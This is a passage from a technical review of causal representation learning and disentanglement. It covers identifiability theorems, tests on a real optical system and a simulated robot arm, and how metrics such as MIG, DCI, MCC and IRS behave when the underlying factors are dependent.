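Zhang and colleagues show that discrete variables can be identifiable from passive observations alone. Their examples include school tests, where the latent variables are skills that a student has or lacks. Three such skills have only eight possible combinations, so ξ can only reorder these eight, in 8! = 40,320 ways. If the graph linking skills to questions is sparse, and no skill's set of questions contains another's, only 48 reorderings are compatible with the graph. These only swap skills or reverse their meanings. If we also assume that having the required skills raises the expected score, six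 remain, which differ only in which skill gets which name.

The theorem has further conditions on the questions and excludes some exceptional parameter values. The causal graph is identifiable only up to its Markov equivalence class, so the direction of some arrows may remain unknown. Pictures may lack the required sparsity, because a single pixel can depend on position, size and hue.

Li and colleagues drop the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. They assume the causal graph is known and allow any mixture of interventions and domains, such as hospitals in different countries. Their algorithm determines which variables the data can separate. In their epilepsy example, sleep and drug treatment affect brain recordings, and a patient's social and economic circumstances influence both sleep and treatment. Researchers who want to simulate a drug's effect need to separate treatment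 from sleep, but may not need to separate treatment from its outcome.

### A light tunnel and a robot arm

Most tests of these methods use simulated data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test from a real optical experiment. A coloured light shines through two rotating polarisers onto a camera. The five causal variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. A computer sets them, so the true values are known exactly.

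They first tested Buchholz and colleagues' method on 10,000 pictures from each of six datasets, one ordinary and five with an intervention. They then repeated the test on pictures from a simulator that received the same inputs but added no noise. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Real pictures | Simulated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Average matched correlation with the true variables | 0.285 | 0.891 |
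| Errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |

On the real pictures, the five runs also produced very different graphs. A supervised model could reliably recover all five variables from the pictures, so the information was present. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to noise from the flickering light and the camera, which the method does not model. This is plausible, but the simulator may also have removed other fine details, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of noise.

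A second method looks for variables that different sets of measurements share. It failed to separate the two polariser angles, even when one set included a sensor reading almost perfectly correlated with one of the angles. The brightness of the picture depends on the difference between the angles, and only faint reflections near the edge reveal each angle separately. None of the three methods in the study, including one for time series, recovered the variables consistently, and most had trouble even with the simulated data.

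The experiment tests only how the variables produce the pictures. The computer imposed the causal relations among the five inputs, so the results do not show whether the methods' assumptions about causal mechanisms hold in nature.

Acartürk and colleagues report better results for estimating the joint angles of a simulated robot arm from pictures. When the data satisfied all the conditions for nonlinear decoders, their label-free method had lower errors on all six joints than a supervised model with labels for 1% of the dataset. Compared with a supervised model with labels for 5%, or about 6,500 poses, it was slightly better on two joints and worse on four. With all the labels, the supervised model's errors were about seven times smaller than the label-free method's on one joint and at least ten times smaller on the other five. The label-free method still needed 1,000 separate examples to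 convert its coordinates into angles.

They then used continuous videos in which the interventions also moved other joints. They reserved some of the code's 32 coordinates for the joint angles. These coordinates explained 0.61 of the variance in the angles with the penalty and 0.23 without it. The complete code explained 0.67 with the penalty and 0.77 without it, so the penalty concentrated the information in the reserved coordinates but lost some of it. This score does not test whether each joint has its own coordinate.

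### How rare are clean interventions?

The guarantee for nonlinear decoders requires two perfect interventions on every variable. Real experiments can fall far short of this. A well-known study of human immune cells measured 11 proteins under nine conditions, whereas the guarantee would require 22 interventions, each affecting only its target. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, note that seven of the nine conditions had known protein targets. These seven covered only six proteins, because two of them acted on the same protein in different ways.

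Wu and colleagues used the measured proteins as latent variables and mixed them with a simulated linear decoder. Their method, which used the causal graph and the intervention targets, recovered the proteins with roughly half the median error of principal component analysis. But a version that ignored the targets was competitive. Wu and colleagues suggest that limited coverage and conflicting interventions made knowing the targets less useful. The graph was also an approximation, because the real proteins affect one another in feedback loops.

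More varied data do not necessarily make causal variables recoverable. Yao and colleagues describe an ecology dataset that Cadei and colleagues collected to estimate treatment effects from high-dimensional observations. The dataset includes both interventions and several views of the same events, but existing methods for these kinds of data did not apply directly because their assumptions did not match the experiment. Yao and colleagues improved the estimates by using an invariance that suited the data, without requiring that invariance to correspond to a clean intervention.

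## Can dependent factors be separated without a causal model?

Causal representation learning relies on interventions, labels or paired observations, and many datasets have none of these. Some researchers try to do without them by defining a factor through its effect on the observation. If size and hue change a picture differently, a model might separate them without learning whether size causes hue, even when most large squares are red.

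### Independent mechanism analysis

In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele and colleagues started from the principle that causal mechanisms contain no information about one another, and applied it to the function f that turns factors into observations. Their example is a room with several people talking and several microphones. Where each person stands affects how their voice reaches each microphone, and people do not normally choose their positions to make these effects match. The effect of one voice on the recordings should therefore carry no information about the effect of another.

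They expressed this idea as Jacobian orthogonality. One justification is that if each factor's effect has a random direction, two directions will almost always be nearly perpendicular when there are many observed variables. They measured departures from orthogonality with the same penalty that Reizinger and colleagues later found in the VAE's objective. Reordering the factors, or applying a separate function to each, does not change the penalty.

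Orthogonality excludes the false solutions that come from the Darmois construction. For example, one such code stores a child's age rank and the child's height rank among children of the same age. Raising the age rank with the height rank fixed makes the child both older and taller, so the first column of the Jacobian has the form (a, b). Raising the height rank makes the child taller but no older, so the second column has the form (0, c). Their dot product is bc, which is zero everywhere only if height does not depend on age. Gresele and colleagues proved the general result for dependent observed variables. They also excluded the rotated codes used in the impossibility theorem, but only when f preserves angles and the rotation mixes in a non-Gaussian factor.

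In simulations with 1,000 random functions of two factors, every learned Darmois code had a penalty clearly above zero. Training normalising flows with the penalty also improved recovery of five or seven factors. However, Gresele and colleagues did not prove full identifiability, and they still assumed the factors were independent.

How much orthogonality restricts f depends on the lengths of the columns. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* shows that if every column has length one, and there are as many observed variables as factors, f can only shift, rotate or reflect. If the columns can have any length, f can do much more, including change polar coordinates to Cartesian ones. In *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to pictures, which have far more pixels than factors, and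 found that it still avoids several kinds of false solution.

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* gives a partial guarantee for orthogonal functions with independent factors. If we know the function f from factors to observations near the limits of the factors' ranges, we cannot smoothly deform it elsewhere without changing the data distribution or breaking orthogonality. But independence and orthogonality together do not always determine the factors. Suppose the observation is a point on a plane whose two Cartesian coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The point's distance from the origin and its angle are also independent, and changing them moves the point in perpendicular directions, so either pair could be the factors.

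### The orthogonality theorems

Simon and colleagues proved two identifiability theorems for functions with orthogonal Jacobians. Both require f to be real analytic and to satisfy a further condition on interactions, described below. Each theorem adds one assumption about the factors:

- **Independent factors:** the factors are statistically independent, and at most one is Gaussian.
- **Dependent factors:** each factor has a bounded range, and every combination of values within those ranges can occur. The combinations need not be equally common.

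The factors are then identifiable up to their order and a separate invertible function for each.

The theorem for independent factors also has to handle the Gaussian point on the plane, so it requires that a factor at the end of its range neither cancel another factor's effect nor send the observation to infinity. Polar coordinates violate this requirement because the angle has no effect at distance zero, and Cartesian coordinates violate it because the point goes to infinity as either coordinate does.

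### Why every combination must be possible

Without independence, requiring the factors' effects to be orthogonal determines very little. Simon and colleagues give the counterexample of the identity map, which uses the observed variables themselves as the factors. Their effects are automatically orthogonal, and a sufficiently flexible distribution over them fits any data perfectly without identifying any underlying factors.

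The sensor readings from the earlier intervention example show the problem and the remedy. They were

x₁ = size + hue and x₂ = size − hue.

The effects of size and hue on the readings, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular. If we treat the readings as the factors, their effects, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular too. Suppose size and hue each range from 0 to 1 and every combination is possible. The possible values of (size, hue) then fill a square, while those of (x₁, x₂) fill only a diamond. For example, x₁ reaches its largest value, 2, only when size and hue are both 1, so x₂ must then be 0. Requiring every combination of factor values to be possible therefore rules out the readings as factors but allows size and hue, however strongly the two are correlated.

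The same reasoning applies to a ball on a rectangular field. In both Cartesian and polar coordinates, changing one coordinate moves the ball at right angles to the direction in which changing the other moves it, but only the Cartesian coordinates can occur in every combination. The Cartesian description is therefore preferred, even if the ball moves mostly along one diagonal, which makes its Cartesian coordinates dependent.

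The ranges must be bounded because an unbounded plane has no edges to align with. If size and hue could take any value, every combination of their sum and difference would also be possible.

### The condition on interactions

The theorems need one more assumption, which concerns pairs of models. Suppose two decoders produce the same pictures, and both have Jacobians with orthogonal columns. At any picture, the columns scaled to length one give a set of directions for each decoder, and a rotation or reflection R turns one set into the other. The proof has to show that R only reorders the directions and flips their signs.

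1. Every combination is possible, so the factor values fill a box, up to a separate rescaling of each factor. The map between the two models takes edges of the box to edges.
2. Along an edge, only one factor varies. The proof shows that R only reorders directions there, and that it stays constant.
3. At a corner, R therefore does not change when any single factor varies.
4. The interaction condition states that if R does not change when factors vary one at a time, it does not change when several vary together.
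5. Because everything is analytic, R is then constant throughout the box.

Step 4 excludes, for example, an R that turns the directions by an angle u₁u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are two factors measured from a corner. This angle is zero while either factor stays at the corner, but not once both move away from it. Orthogonality alone does not rule this out.

Simon and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that such a change would be a joint effect of several factors but not an effect of any one of them, "a mechanism belonging to no factor". This is a reasonable definition of separate factors, but it is hard to check because the formal condition compares two decoders, so examining the true one alone is not enough. If a true and a false decoder differed in this way, the condition would exclude any model class containing both, but it would not determine which one to remove.

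### The 720-model experiment

Simon and colleagues tested the theorems with 720 normalising flows. They used 3, 6 or 9 factors, either independent or dependent, and two kinds of function f. One kind preserved angles, and the other had orthogonal columns but did not preserve all angles. For each combination, they trained 30 flows with the orthogonality penalty and 30 without it.

To make the factors dependent, they typically drew three quarters of the samples from a random neural network and spread the rest evenly over all combinations of factor values. The dependence could be complicated, but every combination was at least a quarter as likely as under an even spread.

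All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Flows with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. Recovery was worse with nine factors, which Simon and colleagues attribute to harder optimisation. For six independent factors, the penalty raised the average DCI score from 0.15 to 0.89 and the mutual information gap from 0.08 to 0.61.

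This is good evidence that independence is unnecessary when the other assumptions hold. The simulations satisfied orthogonality by design, and when the factors were dependent, the flows' latent distribution guaranteed that every combination of factor values was possible. Simon and colleagues describe an extra loss that uses some knowledge of the factors' range to keep training from folding the latent space over itself. They penalised only departures from orthogonality, so the false solutions that the interaction condition excludes apparently caused few problems.

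The method has not been applied to images, because computing the full Jacobian at every training step would take too much computation. The experiment that gave a beta-VAE a more flexible posterior used images, but their factors were independent.

### Independent support

The support of a variable is the set of values it can take. Factors have independent support if every combination of their possible values can occur. Statistical independence is a stronger condition because it also fixes how often each combination occurs.

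Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, derived independent support from a causal definition. They adopted Suter and colleagues' model, in which factors may share common causes but do not affect one another, and added a positivity condition: whatever the common causes are, every value of each factor remains possible. The table setting with a fork and a knife shows the argument:

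1. The waiter may or may not lay the place, and each item is occasionally wrong. A fork is therefore possible under either decision.
2. Seeing a fork makes a laid place more likely but does not rule out an unlaid one.
3. Under either decision, a knife may be present or absent, so both remain possible after we have seen the fork.

If the waiter never made mistakes, positivity would fail. A fork would never appear without a knife, although neither item causes the other.

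The result gives a test that needs no labels, because if positivity holds, a code without independent support cannot be disentangled in this sense. A code with independent support may still not be disentangled. If the fork causes the knife but the waiter makes a mistake 10% of the time, all four combinations of fork and knife still occur, so the support is independent even though one factor causes the other.

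Wang and Jordan turned the condition into a score that is lower when the support is closer to independent. The score was 0.13 for shape, size and rotation in dSprites, 0.14 in a subset where these factors were highly correlated, and 0.27 for three weakly correlated nonlinear mixtures of them. The score therefore detected the mixing where correlation would have been misleading, although this comparison started from known factors instead of learned codes.

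Independent support still leaves many codes to choose from. Let size s and hue h each run from 0 (small, blue) to 1 (large, red), with joint density

1 + 0.9(2s − 1)(2h − 1).

The largest squares are then 19 times as likely to have hue 1 as hue 0, but every combination of size and hue occurs. The correlation between the two is 0.3. The table compares three codes, assuming that size and hue have perpendicular effects of equal strength.

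| Code | Independent | All combinations possible | Perpendicular effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and hue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Size plus hue, and size minus hue | No | No | Yes |
| Size, and hue's rank among squares of that size | Yes | Yes | No |

A penalty on total correlation favours the last code. In that code, a square with size 0.9 and hue 0.5 has a hue rank of 0.32. Shrinking the square to size 0.1 while keeping its rank fixed lowers its hue to about 0.20, so changing one coordinate changes both size and hue. The code still satisfies independent support, because independent variables with positive densities always do. It fails orthogonality, but the sum and difference satisfy it. Of the three codes, only size and hue satisfies both independent support and orthogonality.

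Support is less informative for factors that are only present or absent. Both codes for the fork and knife, including the one with an "exactly one item" bit, use all four combinations, so support cannot distinguish them.

### Other kinds of separate effect

Matthes and colleagues define whether factors have separate effects by which pixels each factor changes, or by how the factors' effects combine. Their factors can have several dimensions, so one factor might contain an object's position, shape and colour.

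| Criterion | Requirement | Where it can fail in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Disjointness (type D) | No pixel responds to two factors | Shadows, reflections, transparency, partial occlusion |
| Mutual non-inclusion (type M) | Neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's | An object visible only through its reflection |
| Sparsity gap (type S) | Mixing factors increases the total number of pixel responses | Factors that share more than half of their pixels |
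| Additivity (type H₂) | The picture is a sum of separate contributions | Most shadows, reflections and occlusion |

Counting pixels shows why the sparsity gap arises. Suppose two one-dimensional factors each affect ten pixels and share three. A coordinate that mixes them affects at least the 14 unshared pixels, even if their effects cancel at all three shared ones. Replacing one factor with the mixture therefore raises the number of affected pixels, summed over both coordinates, from 20 to at least 24. If the factors shared six pixels, cancellation could leave the mixture affecting only eight, and the gap might disappear.

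Disjointness is the strongest criterion and implies the other three. The sparsity gap implies mutual non-inclusion if we describe each factor by the coordinates that affect the fewest pixels. Additivity has weaker versions that restrict only higher-order interactions. Each theorem requires that no factor can be split further under that theorem's criterion, and some need additional conditions on the decoder.

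These criteria can reject mixtures that orthogonality accepts. For example, if size affected only one pixel and hue only another, their sum and difference would each affect both pixels, so the effects would still be perpendicular but no longer disjoint. Matthes and colleagues note that without assumptions about the latent distribution, factors can be identified only up to affine transformations, which can mix them, even with the most restrictive orthogonal functions. This agrees with Simon and colleagues, who make such an assumption by requiring that every combination of factors be possible.

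The pixel criteria work better for separate objects than for different properties of one object. Hue affects every pixel of a coloured square, whereas size affects only those along its edge. If the edges are smooth, the pixels affected by hue include all those affected by size, so both disjointness and mutual non-inclusion fail.

Matthes and colleagues trained autoencoders on simulated data with two, three or five factors whose effects overlapped to varying degrees. They could not optimise the sparsity gap directly, so they penalised observed variables that responded to more than one factor. This worked when the overlap was small, but training was more likely to end in a poor solution as the overlap grew.

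### Do real factors meet the conditions?

Simon and colleagues define a factor by orthogonality, so they do not think orthogonality needs testing on each dataset. But a user may want a property that does not meet this definition, such as the size of a square that grows from its top-left corner.

Orthogonality also depends on how we measure the observation. If the second sensor recorded its reading in units half as large, the readings would be x₁ = size + hue and x₂ = 2(size − hue). The effects of size and hue would then be (1, 2) and (1, −2), with a dot product of −3, even though the square had not changed. Zietlow and colleagues exploited a similar weakness when they added faint patterns to pictures. Rescaling does not affect the criteria based on counting pixels.

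Some combinations of factors never occur. In the scene with a lamp, a pendulum and a shadow, the positions of the lamp and pendulum determine the shadow, so a shadow of the wrong length is impossible. Simon and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply to such deterministic relations, and suggest that interventions could supply missing combinations. They give the example of heating a room on a mountain, which would combine high altitude with high temperature. But the possibility of such an intervention does not add the missing combination to an existing dataset.

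Very rare combinations cause a milder form of the same problem. The strongest correlation that Träuble and colleagues tested satisfied the requirement in principle, but a model might see hardly any examples of the rarest combinations. The 720-model experiment did not test such extremes.

Simon and colleagues present their orthogonality theorems as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The impossibility theorem still holds, because it concerns methods that place no restriction on the decoder. The orthogonality theorems rely on added assumptions about the decoder and, for dependent factors, about which combinations of factor values can occur.

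The added assumptions are not causal, and the recovered factors do not come with a causal graph. Simon and colleagues suggest looking for the graph afterwards, with further assumptions or a few interventions.

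## How is disentanglement measured when the factors are dependent?

To compare disentangling methods, researchers use scores that measure how well a code matches known factors. Most of these scores became standard on datasets such as dSprites, whose factors are independent. When factors are dependent, a coordinate that encodes only one of them also helps predict the others, and a score may wrongly count this as mixing of factors.

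### Scores that hold one factor fixed

For the beta-VAE score of Higgins et al., a linear classifier uses the differences between the codes of paired pictures to predict which factor the pairs share. The score is the classifier's accuracy. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* describes a version that uses two batches of 64 pictures for each comparison.

Chen and colleagues objected that this score does not check whether each factor has its own coordinate. Suppose a code stores size plus hue and size minus hue, and hue varies independently of size over twice the range. Both coordinates then differ about twice as much between pictures that share their size as between pictures that share their hue. The classifier can therefore identify the shared factor almost every time, even though both coordinates mix the two factors.

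Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to avoid such problems:

1. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the dataset.
2. Choose a factor and encode a batch of pictures that share one value of it.
3. Record which coordinate varies least within the batch.
4. Repeat this many times, then link each coordinate to the factor for which it most often varied least.

The score is the share of batches in which this link gives the right factor. In a perfect code, the coordinate for the shared factor does not vary. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) notes that guessing among M factors gives an accuracy of 1/M, so researchers may rescale the score.

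### Scores based on information, prediction and correlation

The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues needs no classifier. For each factor, it takes the information I that every coordinate gives about that factor, and subtracts the second-highest value from the highest:

MIG = average over factors of [I(best coordinate; factor) − I(second-best coordinate; factor)] / H(factor).

Dividing by the factor's entropy H keeps the result between 0 and 1. The subtraction penalises codes that store one factor twice and rotated codes, in which several coordinates give information about the same factor.

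Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three measures, now known as DCI: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a model to predict each factor from the code and records the importance Rᵢⱼ of coordinate i for factor j. Dividing row i by its sum gives proportions pᵢ, and the coordinate's disentanglement is

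Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ)/log d,

where d is the number of factors. Dᵢ is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score weights each coordinate by its total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, to check whether each factor depends on only one coordinate, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

Work on identifiability mostly uses the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the "average matched correlation" of earlier experiments. It pairs each factor with a different coordinate, choosing the pairing π that gives the highest total:

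MCC = (1/d) × max over π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, c_π(i))|.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviews 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. MCC was the main score in 25 of them, and DCI in two.

### A wrong ranking

We can test these scores on the restaurant photographs, where the fork and the knife each appear in half of the photographs and exactly one of them appears in 10%. The correct code has one bit for the fork and one for the knife, while the mixed code has one bit for the fork and one for whether exactly one of the two items appears.

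For the correct code, the fork bit gives 1 bit of information about the fork and the knife bit gives 0.53, a gap of 0.47. The gap is the same for the knife, so the MIG is 0.47.

In the mixed code, the fork bit again carries 1 bit of information about the fork and the "exactly one item" bit carries none, so the gap is 1. For the knife, the fork bit carries 0.53 bits and the "exactly one item" bit carries none on its own, so the gap is 0.53. The average gap is 0.77, so the mixed code scores higher on MIG than the correct one.

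The subtraction causes the error because it penalises the encoder for the information that forks give about knives, which comes from how people lay tables. If the two items were independent, the correct code would score 1 and the mixed code 0.5. The mixed code scores higher when fewer than about 17% of photographs contain exactly one of the two items, which corresponds to a correlation above about 0.65.

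The same calculation gives the following results for the other scores. It assumes that the batches come from the photographs themselves, and that DCI uses a decision tree and measures importance by the entropy each split removes.

| Score | Fork bit and knife bit | Fork bit and "exactly one" bit |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FactorVAE score | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| MIG | 0.47 | 0.77 |
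| DCI disentanglement | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| MCC | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The beta-VAE score cannot distinguish the two codes, because the fork bit alone is enough to tell whether the pictures share the fork. DCI ranks them correctly because predicting the knife from the mixed code requires both bits. DCI gives the correct code a perfect score only if the bits are free of noise. If the fork bit were noisy, the knife bit would help predict the fork, and the DCI score would fall.

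### Scores based on interventions

Suter and colleagues took a causal approach. If a coordinate represents size, it should stay the same when someone changes everything except size. Their interventional robustness score (IRS) tests this for a given coordinate and factor:

1. Set the factor to some value and compute the coordinate's average.
2. Set the other factors too, trying every combination, and find the largest shift from that average.
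3. Average this largest shift over the values of the chosen factor.
4. Divide by the largest shift that occurs when no factor is held fixed, and subtract the result from 1.

A coordinate's score is its highest value for any factor. Setting the factors by intervention prevents a correlation in the data from lowering the code's score. If laying the place causes both the fork and the knife to be present, the correct code scores 1. In the mixed code, the "exactly one item" bit scores 0.44, and the weighted average of this and the fork bit's score is 0.64.

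Suter and colleagues compared five models on dSprites, each with its published settings. The DCI column is an unweighted average over coordinates.

| Model | IRS | DCI disentanglement | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

The beta-TCVAE ranked first on IRS and last on DCI. Suter and colleagues attribute its low DCI score partly to its use of few coordinates, which affects the score when all coordinates are weighted equally. One DIP-VAE coordinate shows more clearly what IRS adds. It varied almost linearly with size and ranked in the top 18% of all coordinates by importance for prediction, but in the bottom 4% by IRS, because changing the position or rotation could still change its value greatly. Averaging over the dataset partly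 hid these effects, whereas IRS is based on the worst case.

Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2022), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, objected that IRS evaluates only the encoder. They found that a model could get a good IRS after very little training while its reconstructions were still poor. They proposed two more scores, both of which first use IRS to assign a fixed number of coordinates to each factor.

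Unconfoundedness measures whether different factors are assigned different coordinates. For each pair of factors, one divides the number of coordinates they share by the number assigned to at least one of them, then averages over pairs and subtracts the result from 1. The mixed fork-and-knife code scores 1, because IRS assigns the fork bit to the fork and the "exactly one item" bit to the knife. The score measures only overlap between assignments, not whether an assigned coordinate also responds to another factor.

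Counterfactual generativeness tests the decoder. For a factor such as the background, one changes the coordinates assigned to it, generates a new picture, and uses a trained classifier to measure how much the background has changed. One then changes all the other coordinates instead, which should not change the background. The score is the absolute difference between the two effects, averaged over factors, and is ideally 1. But because the difference is absolute, a model would also score 1 if the assigned coordinates had no effect and the others had the full effect.

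On dSprites, with one coordinate per factor, three of the four unsupervised models had an unconfoundedness of 0.90. Five factors form ten pairs, so 0.90 corresponds to one pair sharing a coordinate. Counterfactual generativeness was only 0.04 to 0.19. With two coordinates per factor, unconfoundedness fell to between 0.46 and 0.60. Reddy and colleagues saw this drop as a limitation of the models, but the assignment could also be responsible, since a model that stores each factor in one coordinate has no suitable second coordinate to assign.

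They also created CANDLE, a dataset of 12,546 computer-generated images of objects in realistic scenes. Its factors are dependent by design. For example, very large objects do not appear indoors. With five coordinates per factor, unsupervised models scored 0.11 to 0.13 for unconfoundedness and 0.21 to 0.26 for counterfactual generativeness. The models often reconstructed the scene but left out the object. The beta-VAE still had an IRS of 0.85, which supports the objection that IRS does not detect poor generation. The low unconfoundedness is harder to interpret, because giving each of the six factors five separate coordinates would require 30 in total.

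### Minimal and sufficient coordinates

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Rethinking Disentanglement Under Dependent Factors of Variation*, proposed a definition that allows dependence without requiring interventions. A coordinate z should have two properties with respect to its factor y:

- It is minimal if I(z; x | y) = 0. Once we know the factor, the coordinate tells us nothing more about the picture.
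- It is sufficient if I(y; x | z) = 0. Once we know the coordinate, the picture tells us nothing more about the factor.

A fork bit meets both conditions. The only information it gives about the knife is what the fork itself gives. Minimality also rules out a coordinate that depends on nuisances, such as a shadow, which are not among the factors of interest.

To turn the definition into scores, Almudévar and Ortega measure minimality as I(z; y)/I(z; x) and sufficiency as I(z; y)/I(y; x). For minimality, they take the best factor for each coordinate and average over the coordinates. For sufficiency, they take the best coordinate for each factor and average over the factors. If the encoder adds no noise and all values are discrete, the denominators are the entropies of z and y.

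The correct fork-and-knife code scores 1 on both minimality and sufficiency. In the mixed code, the "exactly one item" bit gives no information about either item individually, so its minimality is 0 and the code's average minimality is 0.5. The best coordinate for the knife gives 0.53 bits of information about it, so sufficiency averages 0.77. Both scores therefore rank the correct code above the mixed one.

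Sufficiency is MIG without the subtraction. Chen and colleagues considered this simpler quantity but added the gap to penalise rotation and duplication. Minimality also penalises rotation when the factors are independent, because a coordinate that mixes them contains information beyond any one of them. Neither sufficiency nor minimality penalises duplication, so a code that stores the fork twice and the knife once still scores 1 on both.

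Almudévar and Ortega first tested the scores on constructed codes with four factors. Their own scores were the only ones that reached 1 whenever each coordinate encoded one factor, however dependent the factors were. At the most extreme setting, all four factors were identical, so any weighted average of them was the same variable and no score could distinguish a code that separated the factors from one that mixed them.

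They then evaluated 36 trained encoders on each of three datasets while varying the dependence between factors in the evaluation data. Sufficiency had the most stable rank correlation with the accuracy of predicting a factor from a single coordinate, which is unsurprising because the two measure nearly the same thing. The result for minimality is stronger evidence, because minimality correlated positively with IRS on every dataset and at every level of dependence, whereas most other scores correlated weakly or negatively.

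### Should dependence change the score?

Almudévar and Ortega expect the disentanglement score of a mixed code to rise if the factors become more dependent while the encoder stays the same. For example, a coordinate for fruit shape that also responds to yellow is still a good guide to shape when most yellow fruits are bananas. Joshi and colleagues regard such a rise as an error, because the encoder has not changed.

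Each view suits a different purpose. A coordinate for forks that also responds to knives may predict forks well in the original photographs but will fail if the restaurant stops putting out forks. Joshi and colleagues' requirement better fits the definition that gives each factor its own coordinate, because that definition doesn't restrict how often different values occur.

MCC does not meet this requirement. Let size and hue have correlation ρ, and let the code store size + ½ hue and hue + ½ size. Applying Joshi and colleagues' formula to these two factors gives

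MCC = (1 + ρ/2)/√(1.25 + ρ).

This code's MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.98 when ρ = 0.8. A worse code stores size plus hue in both coordinates, so nobody could recover the two factors separately, but its MCC is 0.71 and 0.95 in the same two cases.

Joshi and colleagues state generally that MCC approaches 1 for mixed codes as the correlation becomes extreme. This does not hold when the weights in a coordinate cancel, as in size minus hue. The MCC of the code that stores the sum and difference of size and hue falls from 0.71 for independent factors to 0.63 at ρ = 0.8. Träuble and colleagues found this kind of mixture in VAEs trained on correlated factors, so MCC would not necessarily overstate how well those models disentangle the factors.

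### When identifiability scores mislead

Joshi and colleagues tested MCC, DCI and R² on codes that they constructed directly from known factors, so that failures of training could not affect the results. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a predictor can explain from the whole code. They examined four situations:

- **Correlated factors.** MCC reached 0.97 for a linearly mixed code. DCI disentanglement made the opposite error and fell close to zero for codes that mixed the factors only moderately. R² did not change with the correlation.
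- **Missing factors.** When a code kept one of ten independent factors and dropped the rest, MCC was still 1, because their implementation averaged only over matched pairs. R² was about 0.1. They also proved that DCI disentanglement approaches 1 with enough data, since a factor that no coordinate predicts has no weight in the average.
- **Extra coordinates.** A code can store an angle as its sine and cosine, neither of which is enough alone. MCC was about 0.85 for such codes, and about 0.65 when ten coordinates shared each factor. DCI stayed near 1. But for linear mixtures, DCI rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to 0.80 with ten.
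- **Random codes.** With half as many coordinates as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. R² stayed near zero.

The last failure arises because MCC is computed from the best matches between coordinates and factors. With m random coordinates and n samples, the highest chance correlation with a given factor is roughly √(2 ln m / n). This formula predicted only 0.48 in the case above. Joshi and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the small sample and to the approximation, which is loose when there are few coordinates. They advise against trusting MCC when there are fewer than about ten samples per coordinate, and recommend reporting the score of a random code for comparison. A benchmark with 64 coordinates and 500 labelled samples falls below that limit.

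Disentanglement is also hard to measure when some factors determine others. In an electrical circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so a code that stores current and resistance loses no information by leaving out voltage. R² and DCI could show that a missing factor was redundant when it was a function of one other factor, but none of the scores did so reliably when it depended on two.

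Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. R² is robust to correlation partly because it does not test whether factors have separate coordinates. The code that stores size plus hue and size minus hue, for example, has a perfect R². R² suits theorems that guarantee recovery up to a linear transformation, but it cannot show that a code is disentangled. The study left out discrete factors and encoders that add noise, so its results do not apply directly to the fork-and-knife example or to a VAE's sampled codes.

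### What the scores require

Every score here requires the true factors for at least some pictures. The further requirements differ:

| Score | Further requirements |
|---|---|
| Beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores | Batches of pictures that share one factor while the others vary |
| MIG | Independent factors, if the ranking is to be reliable |
| DCI | A predictor that suits the data, and enough samples to train it |
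| MCC | One coordinate per factor, and many more samples than coordinates |
| IRS | Interventions, or passive data from factors that do not affect one another |
| Unconfoundedness | The same as IRS, and a chosen number of coordinates per factor |
| Counterfactual generativeness | The same again, with a decoder and a classifier for each factor |
| Minimality and sufficiency | Values that are discrete or divided into bins |

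When the factors are dependent, the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores are affected by how the batches are obtained. In batches drawn from the restaurant photographs, fixing the fork nearly fixes the knife as well. With a drawing program, one could fix the fork and choose the knife independently, but that is an intervention, which a collection of photographs does not permit.

IRS can use data collected without interventions because Suter and colleagues' adjustment formula predicts the effect of an intervention. This formula would fail for the weather stations, since setting the altitude also changes the temperature. Even when no factor affects another, the data must contain every relevant combination of factor values. If no photograph showed a knife without a fork, we could not estimate how the code responds to such a photograph.

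Kim and Mnih called for a reliable score that does not use the true factors, since unsupervised methods are most useful when those factors are unknown. Without labels for the factors, researchers usually judge generated pictures by eye, a practice Eastwood and Williams had set out to replace.

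## What are disentangled representations useful for in practice?

In theory, a disentangled representation should help a model learn later tasks from fewer examples, handle combinations of factors it has never seen, and give people separate controls over its output. Experiments have only partly confirmed these benefits.

### Solving visual puzzles

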